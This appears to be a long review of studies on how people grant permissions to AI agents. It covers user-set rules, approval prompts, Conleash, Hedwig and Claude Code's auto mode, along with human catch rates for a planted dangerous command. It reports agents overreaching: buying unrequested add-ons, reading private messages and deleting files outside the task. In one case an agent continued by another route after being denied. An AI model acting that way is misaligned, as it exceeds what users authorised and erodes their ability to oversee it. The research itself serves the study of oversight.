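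In 611 of the rated cases, the person and the model had disagreed about whether to allow access. After reading the explanation, people agreed with the model in 48.6% of these cases and rejected its decision in 42.1%. They were much more likely to agree when the model had been stricter. People who had allowed access accepted the model's refusal 59.8% of the time, while people who had denied access accepted its approval 27.3% of the time.

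An accuracy score would count all 611 cases as model errors, although people preferred the model's decision in nearly half of them. But they had read an argument for the model's choice and none for their own, so some may have been persuaded to switch even though their original choice wasn't a mistake. Giving half of the participants an equally good argument for their original choice would help to distinguish these switches from real corrections.

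An agent that learns someone's preferences may also learn to allow requests it should refuse. Groschupp and colleagues included six requests that they thought an expert would refuse, such as ones unrelated to the app's purpose. People allowed these 45% of the time. A Mistral model wrongly allowed 15.0% of them when it knew nothing about the user, and 24.3% after it had read people's descriptions of their preferences. GPT-4o's rate fell slightly, from 16.5% to 13.5%, so learning preferences doesn't always increase these errors. A cautious developer might still let personal preferences decide only the requests where either answer is reasonable, and have the agent refuse requests for data that the task plainly doesn't need.

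### Imagined data and real data

Participants who tell an imaginary assistant to "always share" their bank details don't actually share them. Groschupp and colleagues point out that participants may be careless because nothing is at stake, or unusually careful because permission decisions are the only thing they have to think about.

They also made a rare comparison with real behaviour by asking participants to look up the permissions they had granted on their own phones. Participants had also made decisions in the study about 472 of these permissions, and had allowed 77.3% of them. This suggests that imagined choices are a fair guide to real ones, at least for familiar phone apps. But the phones couldn't show which permissions people had refused, so we don't know how often participants allowed something in the study that they had refused in real life.

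Wu and colleagues' questions were also only about sharing data. A traveller could be happy for an agent to give an airline their card number whenever it needs to, but still want to approve each ticket before the agent buys it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of rules that people set by category, covers buying an add-on, posting a public update and permanently deleting an old record, as well as reading private messages.

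Finally, the assistant's errors did no harm. It asked for unnecessary data, and participants could refuse. Nobody who agreed later learned that a shop had leaked the data, or even that the tool hadn't needed it. The participants' answers can show how people respond to a mistake they can catch, but not whether they would want more prompts after a mistake that harmed them. Researchers could add a second round in which participants learn what happened to the data they shared and then answer the same questions again. Any loss would still be imaginary, but it would result from the participant's own choice.

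## Rules set in advance compared with decisions made at the time

Wu and colleagues' participants often chose to be asked again, but they never had to deal with the resulting prompts. In Ting Yan's 2026 experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people set standing rules for an agent and then supervised it under those rules. A standing rule sets a permission, such as "allow", "ask" or "never", in advance for a whole class of actions. In theory, such rules spare the user many prompts and also stop overreach, meaning actions that go beyond the agent's task.

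### A simulated day with 18 actions

Yan recruited adults in the United States through the website UserTesting and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The results cover 113 people, who each earned $10 for about 11 minutes. They all supervised the same scripted agent as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

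The 34 people in the approval group had to allow or deny every action. For the 44 people in the review group, a language model had assessed each action beforehand. It let eight actions run automatically and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.

The 35 people in the rules group first set one rule for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They could choose "Do it automatically" ("allow" for short), "Ask me first" ("ask") or "Never". Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside the categories and ran automatically. Yan also built software that sorts real tools into categories like these and tested it against human labels, but the experiment used fixed category assignments, so sorting errors couldn't affect the results.

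| | Approval group | Review group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on prompts and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the action and the order of events, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 points less than the review group (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

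People in the rules group received 7.1 fewer prompts each than people in the approval group, but five of the prompts they avoided were for harmless actions that no rule covered, so the rules themselves removed only about two. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" in every category and still had to answer 13 prompts.

The rules group spent an estimated 12.9 seconds less than the approval group, but the interval runs from 46.3 seconds less to 20.6 seconds more. Setting the rules took about half a minute. If the same actions came up the next day, people could reuse their rules and would save about 45 seconds, so rules might well save time over longer use.

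### Where the protection was lost

The table shows what the rules group chose. The "allow" and "never" counts for the first three categories follow from totals in the paper's text.

| Category | Necessary actions | Overreach actions | "Allow" | "Ask" | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | 1 | 2 | 1 | 31 | 3 |
| Sending or publishing | 3 | 2 | 2 | 31 | 2 |
| Deleting | 2 | 1 | 5 | 29 | 1 |
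| Private information | 0 | 2 | 2 | 23 | 10 |
| All | 6 | 7 | 10 | 114 | 16 |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts. The 35 participants each faced seven overreach actions, 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them at the time, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

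They were also more likely to approve each of the seven actions than people in the other groups:

| Overreach action | Approval group | Review group | Rules group, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
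| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Part of this difference comes from who saw the prompts, because people who most objected to an action could set "never" and drop out of the last column. If every "never" rule is counted as a refusal and every "allow" rule as an approval, the rules group approved 60% of all overreach. That is still 20 points more than the approval group, so the missing refusals explain only about a quarter of the gap.

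After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited more people for the rules group alone, but this doesn't explain the gap either. Among the 94 people who were randomly assigned, the rules group still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the approval group (9.8 to 40.2).

### Expressing a preference and committing to a rule

Yan explains the result by distinguishing between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. Someone who chooses "ask" expresses a preference for deciding case by case but leaves every actual decision open. Only "allow" and "never" decide anything in advance, and participants chose these for 26 of the 140 rules. On this view, people may know what they prefer in particular cases but be unwilling or unable to turn those preferences into a rule for a whole category.

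The distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that the approvals were mistakes, because Yan counted any action the user hadn't requested as overreach, even if the user wanted it. Nearly everyone in the approval group let the agent call the airport, which most people would probably consider helpful. Someone who is offered $12 travel insurance and wants it also has a good reason to approve it.

The more worrying approvals contradicted what people had said earlier. Before the simulated day, participants judged two examples in each category. The rules group later received 56 prompts to approve a kind of overreach they had said the agent should never carry out, and approved 24 of them. Seventeen of the 35 people approved at least one. They may have given in to the prompt, or found the real offer more appealing than the example, which mentioned an optional add-on but no price.

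At the end, participants also reviewed the actions that had run and marked each one as fine, not what they wanted or unsure. The paper doesn't report these answers, which could help separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones.

### Why so many people chose "ask"

"Ask" is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know what the agent will do. The two examples in the spending category were a ride to the airport, which was a small, necessary fee, and a lounge pass the user hadn't asked for. A "never" rule would have blocked both, and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy both, so someone who wanted only the ride couldn't express that with a single rule. Across all categories, participants gave different answers to the two examples in 66 cases, and 53 of these became "ask" rules.

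But people also chose "ask" when their answers had been consistent. In 22 cases, a participant had chosen "allow" for both examples or "never" for both. Participants then chose the matching rule in only 11 of these cases, and chose "ask" in ten. They may have wanted to avoid deciding, or reasonably suspected that future cases would differ from the examples.

The choices about private information are just as ambiguous. Of 35 people, 23 chose "ask", although none of the day's tasks required private information and "never" would have blocked only overreach. But they didn't know what the tasks would require, and in real life someone might want the agent to search their messages for an address the following week.

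The interface probably contributed too. "Ask" can look like a cautious middle option between "allow" and "never", and "never" blocked a whole category without exception for the rest of the session. More precise options might have led more people to set rules in advance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system with five settings for each folder. One lets an agent read and run files freely but makes it ask before changing anything, so users can settle the low-risk part in advance and still decide about the rest at the time.

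### Why people approved more when they had set the rules

The popularity of "ask" doesn't explain the approvals, because a cautious person could choose "ask" for every category and then refuse all the overreach. Setting a rule may make the prompts seem safer. When people have told an agent to ask before spending money, a prompt about a lounge pass shows them that the agent is following their rule. This may reassure them, so that they pay less attention to the fact that they never wanted a lounge pass.

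Research on privacy has found a similar effect. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2010) reports three online survey experiments that varied how much control students had over the publication of their personal information, but not over what others could then do with it. According to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University (2012), participants with more control shared more sensitive information, with larger and possibly riskier audiences.

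Yan's data give this explanation little direct support. The rules group didn't report feeling reliably more in control than the others. But people in all three groups felt very much in control, which left little room for a difference to appear.

Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many approval prompts, doesn't fit the results of this short session. The approval group had the most prompts but approved the smallest share of overreach. The review group may have been more suspicious than the rules group because its instructions said the agent would ask when unsure, which made each prompt a kind of warning. But the approval group was even stricter without such a warning.

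The groups differed in who made the rules, when people decided and which actions led to prompts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan doesn't claim that it does, and compares the three designs as wholes. A follow-up study could give some participants rules that other participants had set, so that both saw the same prompts. If the people who had set the rules still approved more, that would be good evidence that setting them matters. So far, the result comes from a single-author preprint about one scripted day, in which nobody's money or messages were at stake.

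### Conleash: turning one approval into a narrow rule

Users can set some rules while the agent is working. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes Conleash, a program that can turn an approval into a rule for similar actions. For example, when an agent tries to search a folder of sales documents, Conleash offers to allow searches throughout that folder. If the user agrees, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of the user's whole home directory triggers a new one. An ordinary "Always Allow" button would permit both kinds of search.

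Conleash checks whether an earlier approval covers an action by comparing where the data come from, where they go, how sensitive they are and what the action does. If the action goes further than the approval in any of these respects, the user has to decide again.

In one-hour sessions, sixteen people each worked through six tasks based on recordings of an agent. They used Conleash for three tasks and ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons for the other three. Four tasks included actions that went too far, such as emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors.

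With Conleash, participants chose a reusable permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. 41.9% of the agent's actions ran without a prompt because earlier approvals covered them. Fifteen participants preferred Conleash and one had no preference.

These results suggest that people avoid standing permissions partly because the usual ones are too broad. But Conleash could offer several reusable options in a prompt where the ordinary interface had only one, so even someone clicking at random would have chosen a reusable one more often. Some participants may also have chosen these options only to stop the prompts. Before the study, 13 of the 16 had given that as a reason for using "Always Allow".

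Li and colleagues argue that the new prompts improve safety because they appear just when an agent goes beyond an earlier approval. They report how often participants in their user study granted reusable permissions, but not how often participants refused the actions that went too far. In Yan's rules group, people approved two-thirds of the prompts about overreach, so a well-timed prompt may not stop the action.

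In three further tasks, participants wrote their own restrictions in plain language before working with a live agent. In one task, for example, the agent must not read a private tax document. Conleash enforced 45 of the 48 restrictions and failed on ones that were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". The instructions told participants what to protect, so the results don't show that they would have thought of these rules themselves. Still, everyone could write a firm rule once they knew exactly what was at risk, which fits the idea that many of Yan's participants chose "ask" because they lacked context.

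The same researchers replayed 50 real work sessions through Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a model decides whether an action needs the user's approval. Auto mode let through 285 of 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Most were ordinary operations in the wrong place, such as deleting a folder in another project. The model in Yan's review group referred every overreach action to the user, so people who rely on automated review in practice may have less protection than that group had.

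### Standing rules as preference data

Standing rules seem like good preference data because people set them deliberately and each one covers many decisions. Some are public. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that configuration files in software projects can show which actions an agent may take on its own. Researchers could use these files to compare projects that give agents a lot of freedom with projects that supervise them closely.

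"Never" rules are the easiest to interpret. Ten of Yan's 35 participants chose "never" for private information, but only one did for deletion. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 23.4% would never let it delete files. The questions and participants were quite different, but in both studies "never" was more common for private data than for deletion. But a "never" rule can block more than its author intends. In Yan's experiment, these rules also blocked 11 necessary actions.

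"Allow" rules are harder to interpret because people don't foresee everything they permit. Li and colleagues described four situations in which an "Always Allow" permission had unintended results. In each case, most participants said they hadn't expected the result, and participants typically rated their concern at the top of the scale. A developer who treats an "allow" rule as approval of every action it covers would infer preferences the user doesn't have.

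Rules can also become outdated. Michael and Roesner found that few of the research systems they reviewed let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted. In systems that don't allow this, an old rule shows what the user wanted when they set it, which may not be what they want now.

Some systems learn from users' decisions instead of relying only on fixed rules. *Hedwig* (2026), a system for coding agents, uses a developer's past decisions to predict when the agent should check in. Yan suggests that an agent could notice repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one person. The user would have to confirm the rule before it took effect.

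That confirmation is important. In the rules group, 17 of the 23 people who were prompted about their private messages let the agent read them, although nobody had asked it to. A system that treated these approvals as a general preference would let the agent read messages in future without asking. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or time pressure.

### What an "ask" answer tells a developer

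Many consumers say they want to approve what an agent does. In surveys for Radial, an order-fulfilment company, 34% of people said they would let an AI agent act only if they could approve each step (CXM, 2026). In Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*, three-quarters of consumers were uncomfortable with an agent completing a purchase and paying on its own, even if they could set spending limits and rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues studied software practitioners, who had more experience with agents, and found that 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

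A person who answers "ask" wants to see the action before the agent takes it, but doesn't want to rule it out. As training data, the answer ranks an approval prompt above both acting and refusing. It doesn't show whether the person would approve the action, how many prompts they would tolerate or how carefully they would read them. Developers also can't assume that prompts will protect the user, since most of the overreach in Yan's rules group happened after people had chosen "ask".

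People who give the same answer can also want different things. One person who chooses "ask" for spending may expect to say yes but want to see the price first. Another may want to approve purchases they have requested and never hear about lounge passes. An agent that repeatedly interrupts the second person with unrequested offers follows their rule but doesn't do what they want.

A survey could separate these people by asking whether the agent should suggest purchases they haven't requested, what they would need to know before approving one, and how many prompts a day they would accept. It could then show them a few specific purchases and record which ones they approve. If someone refuses everything they didn't request, the agent could offer a "never" rule for unrequested purchases and keep asking about the rest.

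## Approval clicks in coding agents

The participants in Yan's experiment supervised a scripted agent for about eleven minutes. Programmers who use coding agents answer real prompts for months, sometimes dozens in an afternoon, and each click leaves a record. These records are attractive as preference data because they come from people doing their own work and take no extra effort to collect, but a click can show a preference only if the person read the prompt.

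The largest published figures come from Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its manual mode, which was the default on most subscription plans until August 2026, it shows an approval prompt before running a command or changing a file. Users can turn the prompts off and can interrupt the agent at any time.

### More autonomy and more interruptions

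Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users of its coding agent, Claude Code, by experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking for permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically around 45 seconds.

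Anthropic attributes both changes to a shift in how people supervise. Newcomers check each action before it runs and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since refusing a prompt and interrupting the agent can express the same objection.

The change of mode is unlikely to fully explain the increase, though. Suppose people interrupt at a fixed rate in each mode, and sessions in both modes have the same number of turns. For the change of mode alone to raise the average from 5% to 9%, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others. Experienced users probably also watch more closely or attempt harder tasks.

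The increase in auto-approval doesn't necessarily mean that trust grew. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. Anthropic also notes that people begin with manual approval by default, so part of the increase may come from users adjusting the settings to suit their preferences.

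Claude also stops work to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. A mode in which it plans before starting may also affect how often it asks.

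Agents look worse in *SWE-chat*, the collection of real coding sessions, which draws about 69% of its data from Claude Code. They rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted them in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7% with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. These users are open-source developers who chose to share their logs, and a language model labelled the pushback. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since Anthropic's comparison with interruptions concerns the most complex tasks. But if people object in nearly half of their messages, a log of approval clicks doesn't record most of what they dislike.

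### Why people approve prompts and reject plans

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, had put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic sees the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading, but accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If so, even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. In the February study, Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions that other companies' software took through Anthropic's models as irreversible. The users and tasks were different, but the figure suggests that a high approval rate is normal for agents' everyday work.

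The approval rate can't show which explanation is right. Suppose a user considers a share a of the prompts and approves the rest automatically. If they would object to a share u of the actions on reflection, then

share refused = a × u

A user who refuses 3% of an agent's permission prompts may be reading every prompt and objecting to 3% of the actions. The same rate would result if the user read only one prompt in ten, approved the rest unread, and objected to 30% of the actions they read about. The refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show how many of the agent's actions a user would object to.

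The same equation is more informative about plans. Since a can't be larger than 1, users must object to at least 39% of the plans they see, however closely they read them. People may well read plans more carefully, because a plan describes the whole approach in ordinary language before the agent has done any work. But they may also have more to object to, since someone can reject a plan because they want one item changed, whereas a command to run the tests leaves little to discuss. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore combines a difference in attention with a difference in what people are judging.

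The log also leaves out people who have stopped seeing prompts, so the 97% figure covers only the prompts that remained. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

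### The planted command

To find out whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. If they approved it, nothing dangerous ran. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured.

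Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. The published totals give the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
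| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. This suggests that people may not work well as a second check behind a classifier, at least with prompts like these.

The company used the experiment to justify starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Its interest in the result doesn't make the figures wrong, and the sample is large enough that chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. But the details come from a company blog post that omits the commands and how often testers refused safe ones.

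The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they would lose nothing important if a command deleted their files. That gave them less reason to read carefully than developers working on their own code. But knowing that someone was evaluating them might have made them more careful. The experiment can't show which effect was stronger, so the catch rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

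The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but it may have another cause. Testers who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts in a session, which would make them more common in the group with 50 or more. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Random placement would distinguish between these explanations if the testers who stopped early remained in the comparison.

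People did much better in Yan's experiment, where the approval group blocked more than half of the overreach, but they saw only 18 prompts, each about an everyday action. Shell commands take more effort to understand, even for programmers. This rough comparison suggests that the wording and number of prompts matter a great deal.

If every tester who read the dangerous command refused it, then 13.6% is also the share of prompts they read. By the equation above, a user who reads that share of prompts and refuses 3% of all prompts would, on reflection, object to 22% of the agent's actions. If the user read only 5% of prompts, the figure would be 60%. These figures show how much the meaning of an approval rate depends on attention. They don't estimate what Claude Code users want, because the testers were different people and a dangerous command may stand out more than an ordinary mistake.

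Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used each for different tasks. Both percentages also exclude sessions that the safety system didn't flag.

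Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but points out that it would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode did much worse in the replay of real work sessions described earlier, where most of the overreach was ordinary operations in the wrong place. These are harder to recognise than an obviously destructive command.

### Asking when the user may miss the error

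The simple ask-or-act rule, which compares the expected loss with the burden of a prompt, assumed that a prompt always prevents the error. If the user catches it only with probability k, the agent should ask when

k × q × L > c

Here q is still the chance of an error, L the minutes needed to repair it and c the minutes a prompt takes. In the newsletter example, the expected loss of 8 minutes made a one-minute prompt look like an easy choice. With the catch rates from the experiment, it no longer does:

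| Chance that the user catches the error | Minutes saved by the prompt | Expected loss needed to justify a one-minute prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.00 | 1.0 minutes |
| 17% | 1.36 | 5.9 minutes |
| 13.6% | 1.09 | 7.4 minutes |
| 5% | 0.40 | 20.0 minutes |

At 13.6%, the prompt saves 1.09 minutes and takes one minute, so it is barely worth showing. At 5%, it takes more than twice as much time as it saves. If the user also refuses 3% of correct actions and loses five minutes each time, the prompt takes another 0.15 minutes on average and loses time overall even at 13.6%.

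The one-minute estimate for each prompt may not fit these catch rates, because people who miss nearly everything probably aren't spending a minute on each prompt. If someone clicks "approve" after three seconds and catches 5% of errors, the prompt saves 0.40 minutes and takes 0.05, for a net gain of 0.35 minutes. If a careful reader spends a full minute and catches 80%, the prompt saves 6.4 minutes, for a net gain of 5.4. Developers therefore need to measure c and k together, because both depend on how the person reads.

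Prompts may also make later prompts less useful. Suppose 50 routine prompts reduce the catch rate from 17% to 5%, and the agent then proposes an action with an expected loss of 100 minutes. A prompt about that action would have saved an average of 17 minutes at the start of the session but now saves only 5. If the routine prompts caused the drop, they reduced the expected saving by 12 minutes, or about 14 seconds per prompt. An agent that counts only the time spent on the current prompt will therefore ask too often about small things.

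*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask people to approve actions as they come up. A single request to reorganise a program's login code can lead to dozens of prompts. The usual way to avoid these prompts is an "always allow" button, but Wang, Li and Tian argue that it only ever widens the agent's permissions, because no product they examined narrows them again in a principled way.

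### Hedwig: learning when to check in

A system that learned from people's decisions could drop the routine prompts and keep the important ones. *Hedwig* is an attempt to do this for coding agents. Its designers first surveyed 21 software engineers, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that get past review, and twelve about losing their understanding of their own code. Still, eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up.

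Hedwig directly enforces a developer's firm rules, such as "never write to files under config/prod/", and the language model can't override them. It stores corrections and softer instructions as text, which it shows the language model when a similar task comes up. For everything else, a small statistical model uses 13 features to estimate whether an action can go ahead without a check-in. The features include the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, whether it involves security, how confident the language model is, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions.

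The method is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃ + b)

Here σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and b is a constant. After each decision, the standard version of this method adjusts every weight:

new w = old w + η × (y − P) × x

The value y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, and η scales the adjustment. If the model predicts approval with P = 0.9, an approval changes the weights in proportion to 0.1, while a denial changes them in the opposite direction in proportion to 0.9, which is nine times as much.

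In a demonstration, Hedwig silently allowed actions that scored above 0.90. It also allowed those between 0.20 and 0.90 but listed them for later inspection, and it checked in with the developer only about those below 0.20. A developer can also withdraw trust from one area, such as API changes, without erasing the rest of the history.

The designers tested Hedwig on synthetic personas instead of real developers. They generated 20 decisions for a cautious persona and 20 for a permissive one, and trained the model on each set three times. The agent then added a feature to a small program and extended it, which took 11 changes. For comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks with each persona's preferences written in an instruction file. Another language model read the preferences and judged which changes needed a check-in.

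| Persona | Check-ins the judge wanted | Hedwig: needed / unneeded | Claude Code: needed / unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 4 / 2 | 2 / 0 |
| Permissive | 0 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 |

Hedwig made every check-in the cautious persona wanted but interrupted the permissive one four times unnecessarily. Its designers defend this bias by arguing that a missed check-in is worse than an extra one, which they estimate takes two seconds of a developer's time. Two seconds may be enough to click, but not to read the change or get back to other work. The designers ran each condition only once, and a difference of two check-ins between the personas is too small to show much about how well the system adapts.

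The learned weight on risky kinds of change also moved in the opposite direction from what one would expect for both personas. It moved by 0.24 towards automatic approval for the cautious persona, which denies such changes, and by 0.33 towards a check-in for the permissive persona. Perhaps the program stores this feature with the opposite sign from the paper's description, but as published, the weights don't support the claim that the model had learned what each persona wanted.

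A more basic problem is that every synthetic decision followed from the persona's stated preferences. A persona never gets tired, misreads a command or approves something to meet a deadline. The test can show whether Hedwig recovers preferences from clicks that express them, but not what it learns from clicks made for other reasons.

Real approval clicks could easily mislead Hedwig. When someone approves at least 90% of actions, Hedwig infers that they prefer fewer check-ins and may skip its checkpoint for low-risk plans. The average approval rate across Claude Code users is 97%, well above that threshold. Logistic regression also tends to match the overall approval rate in its training data, so a model trained on such a history would give a typical action a score of around 0.97, high enough for the action to run silently. Hedwig keeps checks on some kinds of change regardless of history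 and records how carefully developers review, but its 90% rule does not distinguish attentive users from tired ones.

### What practitioners say about their clicks

Salerno and colleagues warn against this inference. They interviewed the 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the answers to design the survey. Among those who answered its questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

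The interviews suggest several reasons why people approve requests without reviewing them. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another had a three-hour deadline and no time to read anything. A third said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. In an approval log, all three would appear to trust the agent.

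Among survey respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do, approval of an unusual deletion is better evidence of what the user wants than approval of a repeated test run. But these are self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media. The paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands, and many of them might also have said that they check risky requests carefully.

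People sometimes have a good reason to read less before approving. Most practitioners (82.2%) were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment, where a mistake can do little damage. Their approvals may be deliberate, but an agent that learned from them and then moved to a company's live database would be relying on consent given only for the isolated environment.

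Denials are rarer and generally more informative than approvals, but they can be ambiguous too. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting their limits. Salerno and colleagues give the example of a user who denies an agent access to a passwords file. The user may object to the agent reading that file, or to any action that requires their password. A learning system that records only "denied" can't distinguish the two, so it may avoid the file and look for the password elsewhere.

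An approval can also be read too broadly. Anthropic reports in its engineering post that auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had already agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, and approval of one command doesn't cover every similar command.

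### What to record with each click

An agent has to learn both whether a person accepts an action and whether they want to be asked about it. Even an attentive approval shows only the first. A developer might approve every release of a program to its customers and still want to see each one first, but Hedwig would count those approvals as reasons to stop asking. The four answers in Wu and colleagues' permission study separated the two judgements.

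An approval log could do the same with an occasional follow-up question, such as "Should the agent ask about this next time?" Asking it after every prompt would double the interruptions, so it would be better to ask about a small random sample of actions. The sample should include actions that ran without a prompt, since otherwise the log would omit cases where users wished the agent had asked.

To interpret the click itself, developers would need several other details:

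| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The user's instruction, the exact action and the text of the prompt | What the person agreed to, and whether it was part of the task |
| The available buttons, and whether a click or an existing rule gave permission | Whether anyone made a decision about this action |
| Time on screen, and whether the user opened the details | Whether they could have read the request |
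| The number of earlier prompts in the session | Whether fatigue is likely |
| The environment, and whether the action could be undone | Which later actions the approval might apply to |
| The reason for a denial | Whether the person objected to the action or to the whole approach |
| Later corrections, reversals and complaints | Whether they still accepted the action once they saw its effects |

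None of these signals is enough on its own to show that a user paid attention. A two-second approval may be careless, or it may come from an expert who recognises a harmless command at a glance. Comparing the time with how long the same person usually takes on commands of similar length would help. A long delay doesn't prove attention either, because the user may have been away from the computer.

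Planted prompts could measure attention more directly. With users' consent, a developer could occasionally show a request that no careful person would approve, make sure that approving it has no effect, and record how many people catch it. The developer could then estimate k in the ask-or-act rule from its own users and their projects, instead of using a value measured on paid testers. The tests would have to be rare, because they take up users' time and may teach them to look for tricks instead of real mistakes.

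Developers could use a click as a preference when the person had a fair chance to understand the request and the record shows what they were deciding. If someone approves a command after 60 other prompts without opening the details, developers should log the click as permission for that one command. For training, treating that person's preference as missing would be safer than counting the click as a yes.

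## Irreversible damage and what users say after it

People answer an approval prompt before they know what the action will do, while users who report damage have seen the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper that proposed a file system with five settings for each folder, also collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. The reports contain many judgements users made after the outcome, along with details of what they had permitted beforehand.

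### Collecting and coding 290 reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues, public pages where people report software faults. Another 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

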